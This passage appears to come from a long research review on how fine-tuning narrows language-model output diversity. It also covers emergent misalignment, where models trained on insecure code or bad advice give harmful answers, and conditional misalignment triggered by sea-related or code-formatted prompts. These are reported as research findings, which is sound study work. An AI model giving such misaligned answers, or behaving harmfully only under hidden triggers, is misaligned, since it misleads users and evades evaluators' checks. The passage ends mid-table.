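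To check whether the test questions had appeared in the training data, Karouzos and colleagues searched it for 13-word sequences from each test. Nine tests had almost no overlap. The other six, including HumanEval and IFEval, had 7% to 30% overlap with at least one of the training sets. Diversity fell by an average of 66% on the nine and 57% on the six, so the loss was not limited to tests that overlapped with the training data. But a test can share no text with the training data and still pose a familiar task. For example, some of the training conversations probably included requests for stories and summaries, since people often ask chatbots for them.

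The Instruct line started from the version of the Think model that had completed SFT. A second round of SFT used data without reasoning traces, drawn from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. This made the model's outputs more varied on 13 of the 15 tests and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Further fine-tuning can restore some of the variety that earlier fine-tuning removed. The wider range of sources is a plausible reason, but the new data also had a different format and included new tasks, such as calling software functions.

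DPO then removed most of the diversity the Instruct line had regained. On CNN/DailyMail, another set of news summaries, the average distance between responses dropped from 0.22 to 0.08. The Think line had little diversity left to lose, and DPO even raised it slightly on three tests. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply diversity falls, but not its final level. The similar end points are less surprising given that both lines went through the same two-teacher SFT, drew on the same pool of prompts for DPO and ended with the same kind of reinforcement learning.

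Models with low diversity on one test also tended to have low diversity on the others, across stories, opinions and mathematics. This is the closest result in the study to a general collapse. But the models with low diversity on every test were the six trained on many subjects, so their results can't show that training on a narrow subject causes a general collapse.

### Rewards from a single domain

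The RL-Zero models are more relevant to that claim. Four of them were each trained on about 105,000 prompts, with rewards for mathematics, code, following explicit instructions or general requests. Two more were trained for longer on mathematics or code. The table gives the average embedding distance between responses for four of the 13 versions, on seven of the tests.

| Test | Base model | Think after SFT | Final Instruct model | RL-Zero, mathematics only |
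|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Contested values (PRISM) | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

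Reinforcement learning on mathematics left stories and opinions roughly as varied as before, which is strong evidence against a general collapse from narrow training. However, a model that training has hardly changed will keep most of its diversity, and the RL-Zero models learned much less than the final Think model. Their accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the Think model.

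The model with longer training on code partly answers this objection. It solved 66.5% of HumanEval problems in one attempt, while the base model solved 1.6%. On the eight tests of summarisation, instruction following, stories and conversation, it still had 94% of the base model's diversity. But its score on MBPP, the other set of programming problems, rose only from 23.9% to 25.4%, so learning the expected answer format may explain much of the gain on HumanEval.

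The six RL-Zero models lost some diversity outside the domains they were rewarded on. All six lost between 25% and 34% of the base model's diversity on CNN/DailyMail, but at most 10% on XSum. On Alpaca, three lost about half and the other three lost almost nothing. Yet the effective number of responses to the Alpaca prompts was between 2.0 and 2.3 for all six, compared with 2.2 for the base model. Diversity could fall without much change in this number if the base model's responses fell into two very different groups, such as real answers and off-topic text, and training made one group rarer.

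Karouzos and colleagues suggest that a model loses more diversity the more specific its reward is, but their results for individual tests don't support such a neat ranking. They report that the code model kept 88% of the base model's diversity on average and the instruction-following model 99%. However, the model with general rewards kept only 87%. The 99% also depends heavily on one test, CRUXEval, in which models predict a program's output. The instruction-following model was twice as varied as the base model on that test and averaged 93% on the other 14. With one model per reward, differences of this size could be due to chance.

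### Correct answers, wording and quality

Part of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. Among correct responses, 83% of the loss remained on IFEval, between 57% and 64% on the three mathematics tests, and less than 10% on HumanEval. The HumanEval figure is the least reliable because the base model wrote a working program in 16 attempts for only 23 of the 164 problems (14%), which left very little correct code to compare.

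The narrowing among correct answers makes it less useful to sample several answers and take the most frequent one, a common way to improve accuracy. With 16 samples, this method raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but the final Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%.

Wording often became more varied while meaning became less varied. From the base model to the final Think model, n-gram variety rose on 10 of the 15 tests, but embedding distance fell on all 15. For stories, the n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, which probably overstates the change because base models are prone to get stuck repeating themselves, and repetition lowers this score.

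The responses did not become simplistic. On WildBench, which is graded with checklists, the average score rose from 4.0 out of 10 for the base model to 7.3 for Think and 8.0 for Instruct. A language model preferred the final models' stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. But the final models' stories were far more alike, with an effective number of 2.6 among 16 samples, against 6.9 for the base model. The RL-Zero models kept an effective number of about 7, but their stories were no better than the base model's.

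### Answers without written reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models' long reasoning before each answer leads every attempt to the same result. They started each response with an empty reasoning block, so that the model answered at once. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. They report that diversity did not recover on any test, and conclude that the collapse comes from the model's weights rather than the response format.

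Their own figures show one exception, the final Think model, for which the average distance between summaries roughly doubled on all three summarisation tests, for example from 0.09 to 0.22 on CNN/DailyMail. The summaries also became much worse. On CNN/DailyMail, the share of the Think model's summaries that a language model preferred to the reference summaries fell from 98% to 50%. Some of the extra variety therefore probably reflected lower quality. On the other 12 tests, the average distance stayed at 0.12, so the broader conclusion holds for most tasks.

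### Similar answers from different models

Researchers often cite *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) for a wider comparison than Olmo 3, which is only one family of models. *Artificial Hivemind* used open-ended requests from real users and found that responses were alike both within a single model and between models from different developers. Switching between chatbots may therefore add less variety than users hope.

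Schaeffer and colleagues dispute several parts of this evidence. The best-known example was that metaphors about time fell into just two clusters, but Schaeffer and colleagues' plots, cluster analyses and labels all contradicted this. They also object to using responses to unrelated prompts as the baseline, because even inventive answers to one question look alike by comparison. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they do not claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real. Even if it is, similarity among finished models can't show which stage of training caused it, or whether the base models were already alike.

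D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with human stories written for the same 44 prompts. They took the prompts and the human stories, which were 200 to 300 words long, from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction. Annotators read one story and then chose which of two others had the more similar narrative. This is easier than rating creativity, and pairs of annotators agreed on 86% of a sample of 100 comparisons.

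When the first story came from a model, annotators given a human's story and a different model's story chose the model's 91% of the time. Even when the first story was by a human, they chose the model's story over another human's in 73% of judgements, though this is based on only 11 comparisons. D K and Hatzel interpret this as models converging on an average story, which resembles many human stories but lacks what distinguishes them from one another.

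An automated version of the test, which agreed with the annotators 82% of the time, covered all ten models. When one of the two candidates had the same author as the first story, the test selected it between 80% and 90% of the time for most models. The figure for humans, counted as a single author, was 31%. Part of this gap arises because the human stories come from many people, and one person who answered the same prompt twice might also repeat themselves. This objection does not apply to the similarity between different models.

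Three of the ten were the same Olmo 3 Instruct checkpoints that Karouzos and colleagues studied. The checkpoint after SFT was the least repetitive of all ten models, and those after DPO and reinforcement learning were more repetitive. The embedding distances fell from 0.28 after SFT to 0.23 after DPO and 0.20 at the end. Narrowing therefore continued after SFT by two quite different measures. D K and Hatzel left out the base model because it didn't write coherent stories or keep to the word limit. This is a reason for caution about the base model's high diversity score for stories, since some of that diversity must be incoherence.

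### Is the base model a neutral reference?

A base model may already be less varied than the text it learned from, and comparing a fine-tuned model with it would not reveal this. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, examined this in three model families whose training data are public. They took openings of three to five tokens from the training text and compared the next two to four tokens in the original with the model's continuations. A text usually contains a given opening only once, so they could not measure the variety of continuations for each opening separately. Instead, they calculated an entropy from the embeddings of openings and continuations together and subtracted the entropy of the openings. The table gives the exponential of the result, which they interpret as an effective number of distinguishable continuations.

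| Model family | Training text | Random draws from the model | Most likely token at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 339 | 297 | 219 |
| Pythia | 263 | 242 | 176 |
| GPT-Neo | 260 | 239 | 179 |

Even when sampled from the full probability distribution, the models' continuations were 8% to 12% less varied than the original text. The gap also appeared with larger models and longer passages, but it shrank when the models had more of the original text as context. With 32 tokens of context and 16-token continuations, OLMo scored 516 and the training text 524. So some narrowing happens before fine-tuning, but it looks small compared with the losses in the Think and Instruct lines. The two studies use different measures, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

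Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that when cross-entropy training has converged, a model's average token entropy equals its training loss. At that point, scaling all the token scores slightly up or down can't reduce the loss. This is possible only if the average log-probability the model gives the real tokens matches what its own probabilities imply. Since the loss can't be lower than the entropy of the data, neither can the model's average token entropy.

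They checked this on several sizes of OLMo 2, and entropy matched the loss closely. They conclude that pretrained models err by giving some probability to tokens that don't belong, rather than by being overconfident. Both findings can be true because they rest on different measures. Token entropy measures uncertainty at each point in a real text and includes implausible tokens, while Wu and Farnia measure how far whole continuations spread out in an embedding space, where many different tokens may count as nearly the same.

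After SFT on a broad set of instructions, OLMo 2's token entropy fell on both the fine-tuning data and the pretraining text. Entropy again matched the loss on the fine-tuning data, and Zucchet and Linderman attribute the fall there to the low entropy of those data. On the pretraining text, entropy no longer matched the loss. SFT is unlikely to have made the model better at predicting that text, so the model had presumably become overconfident there. This is evidence that SFT can lower token entropy well outside its own data, although it concerns predictions of existing text rather than the variety of the model's responses.

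### Less entropy, put to better use

Average token entropy ignores response length and whether the uncertainty affects meaning. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) argue that this makes fine-tuning look worse than it is. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of four tasks, they sampled 100 responses to each of 100 prompts and estimated the entropy of the whole response, including uncertainty about when it ends.

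The entropy per token fell in every case. Converted to an effective number of choices per token, it dropped from 8.2 to 3.1 for Llama's stories and from 8.7 to 2.2 for Gemma's. Whole-response entropy gave a less uniform picture:

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −27% | −76% | −88% |
| Programming | −61% | −61% | −97% |
| Completing a passage | −87% | −81% | −53% |
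| Stories | +2% | −64% | +29% |

After fine-tuning, Gemma's stories became more predictable word by word, but whole-response entropy rose because the stories were longer. In base models, longer responses usually had less entropy per token than shorter ones, a sign that they were becoming repetitive. Fine-tuning weakened or reversed this tendency in 11 of the 12 comparisons. This counts against the idea that fine-tuned models give simplistic responses, at least for models with broad instruction training.

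Cheng and colleagues then measured how strongly entropy per token was related to the embedding distance between responses, controlling for task, prompt, length and model family. The slope was almost three times as steep in the tuned models as in the base models (2.01 compared with 0.69). They conclude that fine-tuning reorganises uncertainty so that more of it concerns differences in meaning. A base model's uncertainty may involve many details that hardly affect the content of its response.

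This is a good reason not to treat a fall in token entropy as an equal fall in variety, but it doesn't show that tuned models are more varied. At an average level of entropy, the tuned models' responses were less diverse in meaning than the base models'. Leaving aside the effects of length, the two slopes imply that a tuned model is more diverse only when its entropy is at least a quarter of a standard deviation above the average. Tuned models are mostly below the average, since fine-tuning lowered entropy per token in every comparison. In that range, their steeper slope widens the gap in diversity between them and base models with the same entropy. Cheng and colleagues call their analysis descriptive rather than causal.

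### Asking for variety

If fine-tuning has only made some responses less likely, a suitable prompt might bring them back. Zhang and colleagues proposed a prompting method for this, called verbalised sampling, in 2025. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the user asking for several responses with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. The method is meant to counter the effect of human raters' preference for familiar text, since a model that has to write a list can't give only the most typical response.

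*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalised sampling with asking for all the answers, using simple questions with many valid answers. The table shows the percentage of possible answers the models covered after listing up to 100.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for all answers | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| Ask for all answers with probabilities | 93.8 | 87.2 |
| Original wording of verbalised sampling | 89.3 | 77.6 |

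Asking for a list recovers a great deal of variety, but including probabilities adds little and sometimes reduces it. These fine-tuned models can still produce nearly all the answers, even if repeated single requests might keep returning the same few. Someone who wants twenty names for a boat is therefore better off asking for all twenty at once.

Getting models to write varied stories is harder. D K and Hatzel had models write in turn, showed each one all the earlier stories, and asked for a story as different as possible. Each model repeated itself less, but the models' stories were still much closer to one another than to human ones. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 helped only the Olmo 3 checkpoint after SFT, whose rate of choosing its own story as the closer match fell from 99% to 77%. It had little effect on the checkpoints after DPO and reinforcement learning.

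Karouzos and colleagues conclude that no inference-time intervention can fix diversity collapse by itself. Their evidence is the experiment with empty reasoning blocks, which tests only one of many possible interventions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raised measured diversity, and Yun and colleagues had already obtained more varied responses by leaving out the chat template. Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion is wrong for short answers, but for stories, neither telling models to be different nor raising the temperature has brought them close to the variety of human writers.

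## When narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

Narrow fine-tuning can also change what a model says about unrelated subjects without an obvious loss of variety, as with the furniture shop's model, whose suggestions for Saturday all cost money. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 and reported in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

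Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose solutions contained security flaws but didn't mention them. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, whereas the original model never did. For example, when asked for its philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans.

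The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes several control experiments. A model trained on the same prompts with secure code showed no misalignment. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the users in the data requested it for educational purposes. So neither the subject nor the code itself was enough to cause misalignment. The insecure-code model refused harmful requests much more often than a "jailbroken" model trained to comply with them, but it gave more harmful answers to ordinary questions.

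Models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment, but in Jin and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, smaller training sets lowered entropy further. Because the training methods differ, this is only weak evidence that emergent misalignment and entropy collapse are separate effects.

Rates vary widely between models and questions. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model, and found misalignment in only about 2% of answers. Most of it came from two questions, about what the model would wish for and how to make a quick buck. Training on harmful advice in plain language can have a stronger effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, with eight answers to each of 168 unrelated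 prompts. The medical and sports models each gave misaligned answers 27% of the time, and the financial model did so 35% of the time.

### A mixture of answers

Yu and colleagues' formula for separating right and wrong answers also works for normal and misaligned ones. If a model gives misaligned answers to a question 20% of the time, the choice between the two kinds of answer has an entropy of 0.50 nats. If both kinds are as varied as the normal answers were before training, the whole-response entropy rises by 0.50 nats and the effective number of answers grows by a factor of 1.65.

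Entropy can still fall if the misaligned answers are much more alike than the normal ones. In the extreme case, a model that gives normal answers four times out of five gives the same misaligned answer the rest of the time. Its entropy then falls if the normal answers have more than 2.5 nats of entropy, but by less than a fifth, so the model can't have collapsed into a single harmful response.

An average rate of 20% could nevertheless come from a model that always answers one question in five harmfully and never the others, so that no single question gets both harmful and harmless answers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that a model can give both kinds of answer to the same question. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. They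 sampled 100 answers to each test question. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, and when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. The model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions without the reference to the sea.

Incoherent answers also make a model's outputs more varied. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes a model trained on unusual aesthetic preferences. The researchers sampled 1,200 answers to eight questions. About 72% were coherent and not misaligned, 4.5% were coherent but misaligned, and 23.5% were incoherent. The entropy over these three categories is 0.72 nats, compared with zero for a model whose answers are all coherent and not misaligned. But much of this extra variety isn't useful, because it comes from incoherent answers.

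In response to a referee, Betley and colleagues tested GPT-4o at several temperatures and found misaligned answers at all of them, with no clear pattern. If these answers had come only from unlikely tokens, they should have become rarer as the temperature fell. The researchers suggest, as an intuition rather than a rigorous explanation, that several personas may be active for each request, some of them misaligned, and that sampling determines which one appears.

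No published study appears to measure the entropy or diversity of free-text answers from emergently misaligned models. Some of their misaligned answers may well be repetitive. For example, according to The Decoder, the models often named Hitler or Stalin as inspiring historical figures. But showing whether their answers as a whole had become less varied would require repeated samples from each model before and after training.

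### Why the broad change is easier to learn

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a model trained on bad medical advice learns to give harmful answers on many subjects much more easily than it learns to give bad advice only about medicine. Soligo and colleagues obtained the narrower behaviour by adding a KL penalty on questions from other domains. The resulting model gave bad medical advice but no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

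The researchers then compared the two solutions on the medical training data. The general solution had a lower loss and needed a smaller change to the weights to reach a low loss. It was also more stable, since random noise in the weight changes raised its loss more slowly. When they removed the KL penalty and continued training, the narrow model reverted to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

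The general model may have a lower loss because a narrow model has to recognise a medical question before it gives bad advice, and cross-entropy heavily penalises occasional failures. For example, if the general model assigns each token in the bad advice a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69 nats per token. The narrow model might assign 95% of the tokens a probability of 0.6, but the rest only 0.001 because it fails to recognise the subject. Its average probability would be higher, but so would its loss, at 0.83 nats per token. However, language models are usually good at recognising medical questions, so it is unclear why they would fail often enough for this to matter.

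Zhang and colleagues provide independent evidence that ordinary training favours the general solution. In most of their experiments, models with lower loss on the narrow training data were more misaligned on other questions. They also trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and no run was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower loss.

The general solution is a simple change to the model, but it doesn't necessarily make the model's text simple. "Give harmful advice" is a shorter rule than "give harmful advice about medicine", yet a model that follows the shorter rule can still write a long, intricate plan for a fraud. The rule also doesn't determine how many different plans the model would produce if a user asked repeatedly.

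Cundy tested whether the limited capacity of LoRA adapters causes the broad change. He hypothesised that a small adapter lacks the capacity for the new features that insecure code requires, so training strengthens an existing persona that would write such code. A very small adapter would learn too little to have much effect, while a very large one could learn the task without changing the persona. Misalignment should therefore peak at intermediate ranks. Cundy trained adapters at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds each. The loss on new examples of insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose, and average misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50, as predicted.

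The result is fragile, as Cundy acknowledges, because the rates were low and two questions produced most of the effect. For ranks above 192, Cundy also had to round numbers in the model to 4 bits to fit it into memory, so the rank wasn't the only thing that changed. Betley and colleagues also cite later work in which models became misaligned when researchers trained all the weights without an adapter. Limited capacity may strengthen the effect, but it doesn't seem necessary for it.

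### Answers in character

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, come closest to measuring variety in these models, although they used ratings instead of free text. They compared the original versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with versions trained on secure or insecure code. Each model played 100 characters, and each character answered each of 30 questions about morality ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5. They also gave GPT-4o a personality questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

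| Measure | Original | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral ratings at either end of the scale | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Personality ratings at either end of the scale | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |
| Cases where repeated moral ratings differed by four points or more (out of 3,000) | 0 | 2 | 109 |

After insecure-code training, the characters gave more extreme ratings and were less consistent when they rated the same statement again. They also differed more from one another, with the spread of their average moral ratings increasing by 70% across the four models. Repeatability, measured as the inverse of the average standard deviation of repeated ratings, fell by 75% after insecure-code training and by 60% after secure-code training. Much of the instability therefore came from fine-tuning on code in general.

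The ratings had less nuance, which is a kind of simplification, but they were also less repeatable, and a fixed response to each prompt would have made them more so. However, a higher standard deviation doesn't necessarily mean higher entropy. A character that gives ratings of 2 and 3 equally often has the same entropy as one that gives 0 and 5 equally often, but a fifth of the standard deviation.

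The sampling temperature of 0.1 further complicates the comparison. If a model gives a 4 with 60% probability and a 3 with 40% probability at a temperature of 1, it gives the 4 about 98% of the time at 0.1. A model can therefore look highly repeatable in this test and still vary its answers at ordinary settings. The drop in repeatability may mean that the top ratings became closer in probability, rather than that the whole distribution spread out.

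Costa and Vicente ruled out some simpler explanations. None of the four models lost a statistically detectable amount of accuracy on MMLU after insecure-code training. To test whether GPT-4o could still follow the answer format, they had it look up numbers in a table, and all three versions answered correctly 300 times out of 300.

Without any role-play, the insecure-code versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 tended to rate all five areas of morality in the questionnaire highly, whereas the originals had rated care and fairness above authority and purity. This is closer to a collapse into a simple pattern, but it doesn't look like the pattern of a stock villain. When the original models played cruel characters, such as a vindictive gossip columnist, they rated care and fairness low, while the insecure-code models still rated both highly.

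The researchers use "persona-model collapse" to mean a deterioration in how a model internally represents different characters. In one of the Qwen models, they recorded the internal states for 1,000 characters and calculated the effective number of directions in which those states varied. In the last layer, this number was 10.5% lower after insecure-code training than in the original model. The drop was about 7 percentage points larger than after secure-code training, but this gap averaged only half a point across all 94 layers. The evidence is suggestive, not firm, because there was only one training run of each kind. Even if the result is confirmed, a model with less varied internal representations can still give less repeatable answers.

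### Code in answers to ordinary questions

The change in a fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, looked much more like a general collapse. After training on either secure or insecure code, it answered most open-ended questions with code. The judge could score only 18 of 240 responses from the insecure-code version. On the moral questionnaire, 75% of that version's ratings were 5, up from 32% before training, but its repeated ratings became less stable.

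Costa and Vicente left this model out of their main analysis because secure code had damaged it almost as much, which suggested it was sensitive to fine-tuning in general. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of misalignment, but it was the model most relevant to the claim about collapse. The format of harmless training data from a single domain had carried over to its answers to unrelated questions, much as labels did in mT5.

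Code-like answers also make misalignment harder to measure. In Cundy's experiment, models with a lower training loss answered in code more often, and the judge usually rated such answers as less coherent. The standard method counts only coherent answers as misaligned, so the decline Cundy observed at high ranks may partly be a side effect of this filter. A 2025 study by Dickson, cited in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), found that the measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the response's format.

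A prompt that resembles the training data can bring out behaviour that an ordinary prompt does not. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them with and without an instruction to put each answer in a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers when 20% or 90% of the training data was insecure code.

| Model and prompt | 20% insecure code | 90% insecure code |
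|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | below 0.4% | below 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, Python string | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, ordinary prompt | below 2.1% | below 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1, Python string | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Further training on as many as 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations also failed to remove the misalignment under code-related prompts. Yun and colleagues found that a learned chat template can control how varied a model's responses are. So a narrowly fine-tuned model might likewise become repetitive only on prompts that resemble its training data, and tests that use only ordinary prompts would not detect this.

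Across the models Zhang and colleagues trained, the standard questions almost always produced the most misaligned answers when asked in plain text rather than in other formats, such as code. Most of their training sets consisted of advice in ordinary language, so the plain version may have most resembled the data.

Differences in response length can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to make misaligned models well behaved again almost at once. The researchers traced most of this recovery to a difference in response length between the datasets. After equalising the lengths while preserving the content, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

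### Harmless traits spread too

Harm may play no special role in these changes. On a sceptical view, fine-tuning strengthens whatever feature the training examples share, and the model then shows that feature wherever it fits. In emergent misalignment, the shared feature happens to be harmful. In Betley and colleagues' *Weird Generalization* (2025), a model trained on archaic bird names took on a nineteenth-century manner in other contexts too.

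*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is easy to find datasets that look like ordinary training data but cause unexpected behaviour elsewhere. An automated search found 6,575 of them across eight behaviours. Many had the same side effect in models of different families and sizes.

Even data without harmful content can produce misaligned answers. In *Position*, training on unusual aesthetic preferences made 5.9% of coherent answers misaligned, and training on scatological preferences made 4.5% misaligned. The paper compares these rates with the 4.0% that other researchers reported after training on insecure code. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted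 ones.

Fine-tuning isn't always necessary to change a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, put harmless facts from Hitler's biography in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. After five to ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. Its weights hadn't changed, so it must already have been able to produce this persona.

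The control experiments are compatible with the sceptical view, because secure code lacks the harmful feature that insecure code shares with bad advice. But the view explains little if researchers can identify the shared feature only after seeing the results. It is more convincing where it predicts which prompts will be affected. Zhang and colleagues recorded their models' internal responses to the test questions before any narrow training, and these responses accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores after training. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment appears more readily when the training and test prompts have a similar functional structure, and when a prompt leaves more room for a coherent harmful answer. The second condition may be why open questions about wishes or money produce so much misalignment.

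The spread is also too uneven for one simple pattern to explain. Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. Like the spillover theorem, the sceptical view predicts that behaviour on other tasks will change, but not that entropy will fall. A shared feature such as a choice between two labels leaves few possible answers, but a model that adopts a nineteenth-century manner may still say many different things about ships or medicine. Researchers could test directly whether entropy falls by fine-tuning models on a sample of the datasets in Ye and colleagues' collection and measuring the diversity of their responses to unrelated prompts before and after.

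## Misalignment, capability loss or neither

If such an experiment found that responses to unrelated prompts had become less varied, some people would say the model had become less capable and others that it had become misaligned. A developer who wanted consistent answers might see no fault. The diagnosis affects the choice of remedy. For example, more practice may restore a lost skill, but it won't help if the training itself rewards giving everyone the same answer.

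### A helpful model with less range

The argument that the change is a capability loss starts from a narrow definition of alignment. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Paul Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The definition concerns motives, not knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if the assistant believed the person wanted apples. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave the example of a misaligned system that wants lots of paperclips when humanity wants to flourish.

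By this definition, a model that suggests "Serenity" for 18 boats out of 20 can be aligned but able to generate few names. It might also be able to generate other names but incorrectly predict that the user wants the most typical one. The definition allows an aligned assistant to make that kind of mistake.

But it is hard to say what a language model is trying to do. Christiano acknowledges that concepts such as intention and motive are unclear when applied to an AI, and warns against inferring its aims from its training objective. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but people don't necessarily aim to have as many children as possible. He adds that it may be meaningless to ask whether a very weak system is aligned, for example if it can't recognise or communicate with the person it serves. The mT5 model that answered "True" when asked for a translation was arguably close to being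 that weak.

### Lost ability or a changed habit

"Capability loss" may also be the wrong term, because a model that has stopped giving certain answers may still be able to give them. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) suggest in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that a model has a capacity if a prompt in ordinary language can consistently bring it out. In such a case, the change is in the model's propensity to use the capacity unprompted. The Countdown model is a partial example, because it could complete abandoned solutions once researchers supplied the opening.

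Random draws are a harder case. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites a study by Jang and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models kept giving one answer when asked to draw at random from a distribution. The problem grew with each stage of post-training, but the models could still describe the distribution correctly. Knowing the distribution isn't enough to sample from it, because a model that answers each request separately can't check how often it has already said "heads". The variety has to come from its token probabilities or from something in the prompt, so some researchers have the model produce a random string before it makes the draw.

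Other studies suggest that forgetting is often shallow. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, cites several cases in which special prompts or a little further training restored a skill that a model seemed to have lost. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) trained models on random labels to make them forget a task, then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states. The training had hardly affected how well the probe could do the task. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), fine-tuning almost stopped a model from writing stories with a twist, but the model relearned the skill from fewer examples than a control model needed.

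These forms of recovery differ in how much they reveal:

| What brings the missing answers back | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| A differently worded request | The model can still give these answers but no longer does so by default |
| An opening supplied by the user | The model can finish such answers, but may be unable to start them |
| A little retraining | Much of the ability survived, provided that a model without it would need more retraining |
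| Nothing, although a probe finds the relevant information | The model has kept information that it may be unable to use |
| Weights copied from the base model | Very little, because the ability may have returned with the weights |

The last row applies to *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), which restores the pretrained weights in some of a fine-tuned model's layers. This made answers to open-ended questions more varied while keeping most of them correct, and it helped even when combined with verbalised sampling. Restoring the same number of layers at the start or end of the network worked less well, so the loss of variety seems to depend on some layers more than others. But these results don't show that the fine-tuned model could have given the extra answers without the pretrained weights.

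Some declines look more like lost ability. When Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on medicine, it got better at medical questions but far worse at mathematics. In 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task they tested, performance collapsed on at least one benchmark. But a low mathematics score doesn't show whether a model has lost the ability to calculate or has only stopped writing out its working, as models trained on short answers may do.

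### When the right output is a distribution

Calling lost variety misalignment makes most sense when no single response can be right by itself. Jo reproduces a Pew survey question in which 53.8% of Americans called more spending on education a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% gave it a lower priority, and 3.9% opposed it. If a pollster rehearsed this survey with a model that answered "a top priority" every time, each response would match the most common view, but the full set would misrepresent nearly half the population.

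Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. They distinguish this from Overton pluralism, in which a model presents all the reasonable answers, and steerable pluralism, in which it can faithfully adopt a particular perspective on request. Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions the public considers acceptable.

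"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" argues that pretraining encourages distributional pluralism, because cross-entropy rewards a model for reproducing the proportions in its data. Preference training instead aims at an average preference and treats people's disagreements as noise. The paper tests this by comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions about social values and personality. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the distributions of the models' answers and people's answers, which is zero if the two are identical.

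| Model | US answers, base and tuned | Japanese answers, base and tuned | Personality test, base and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
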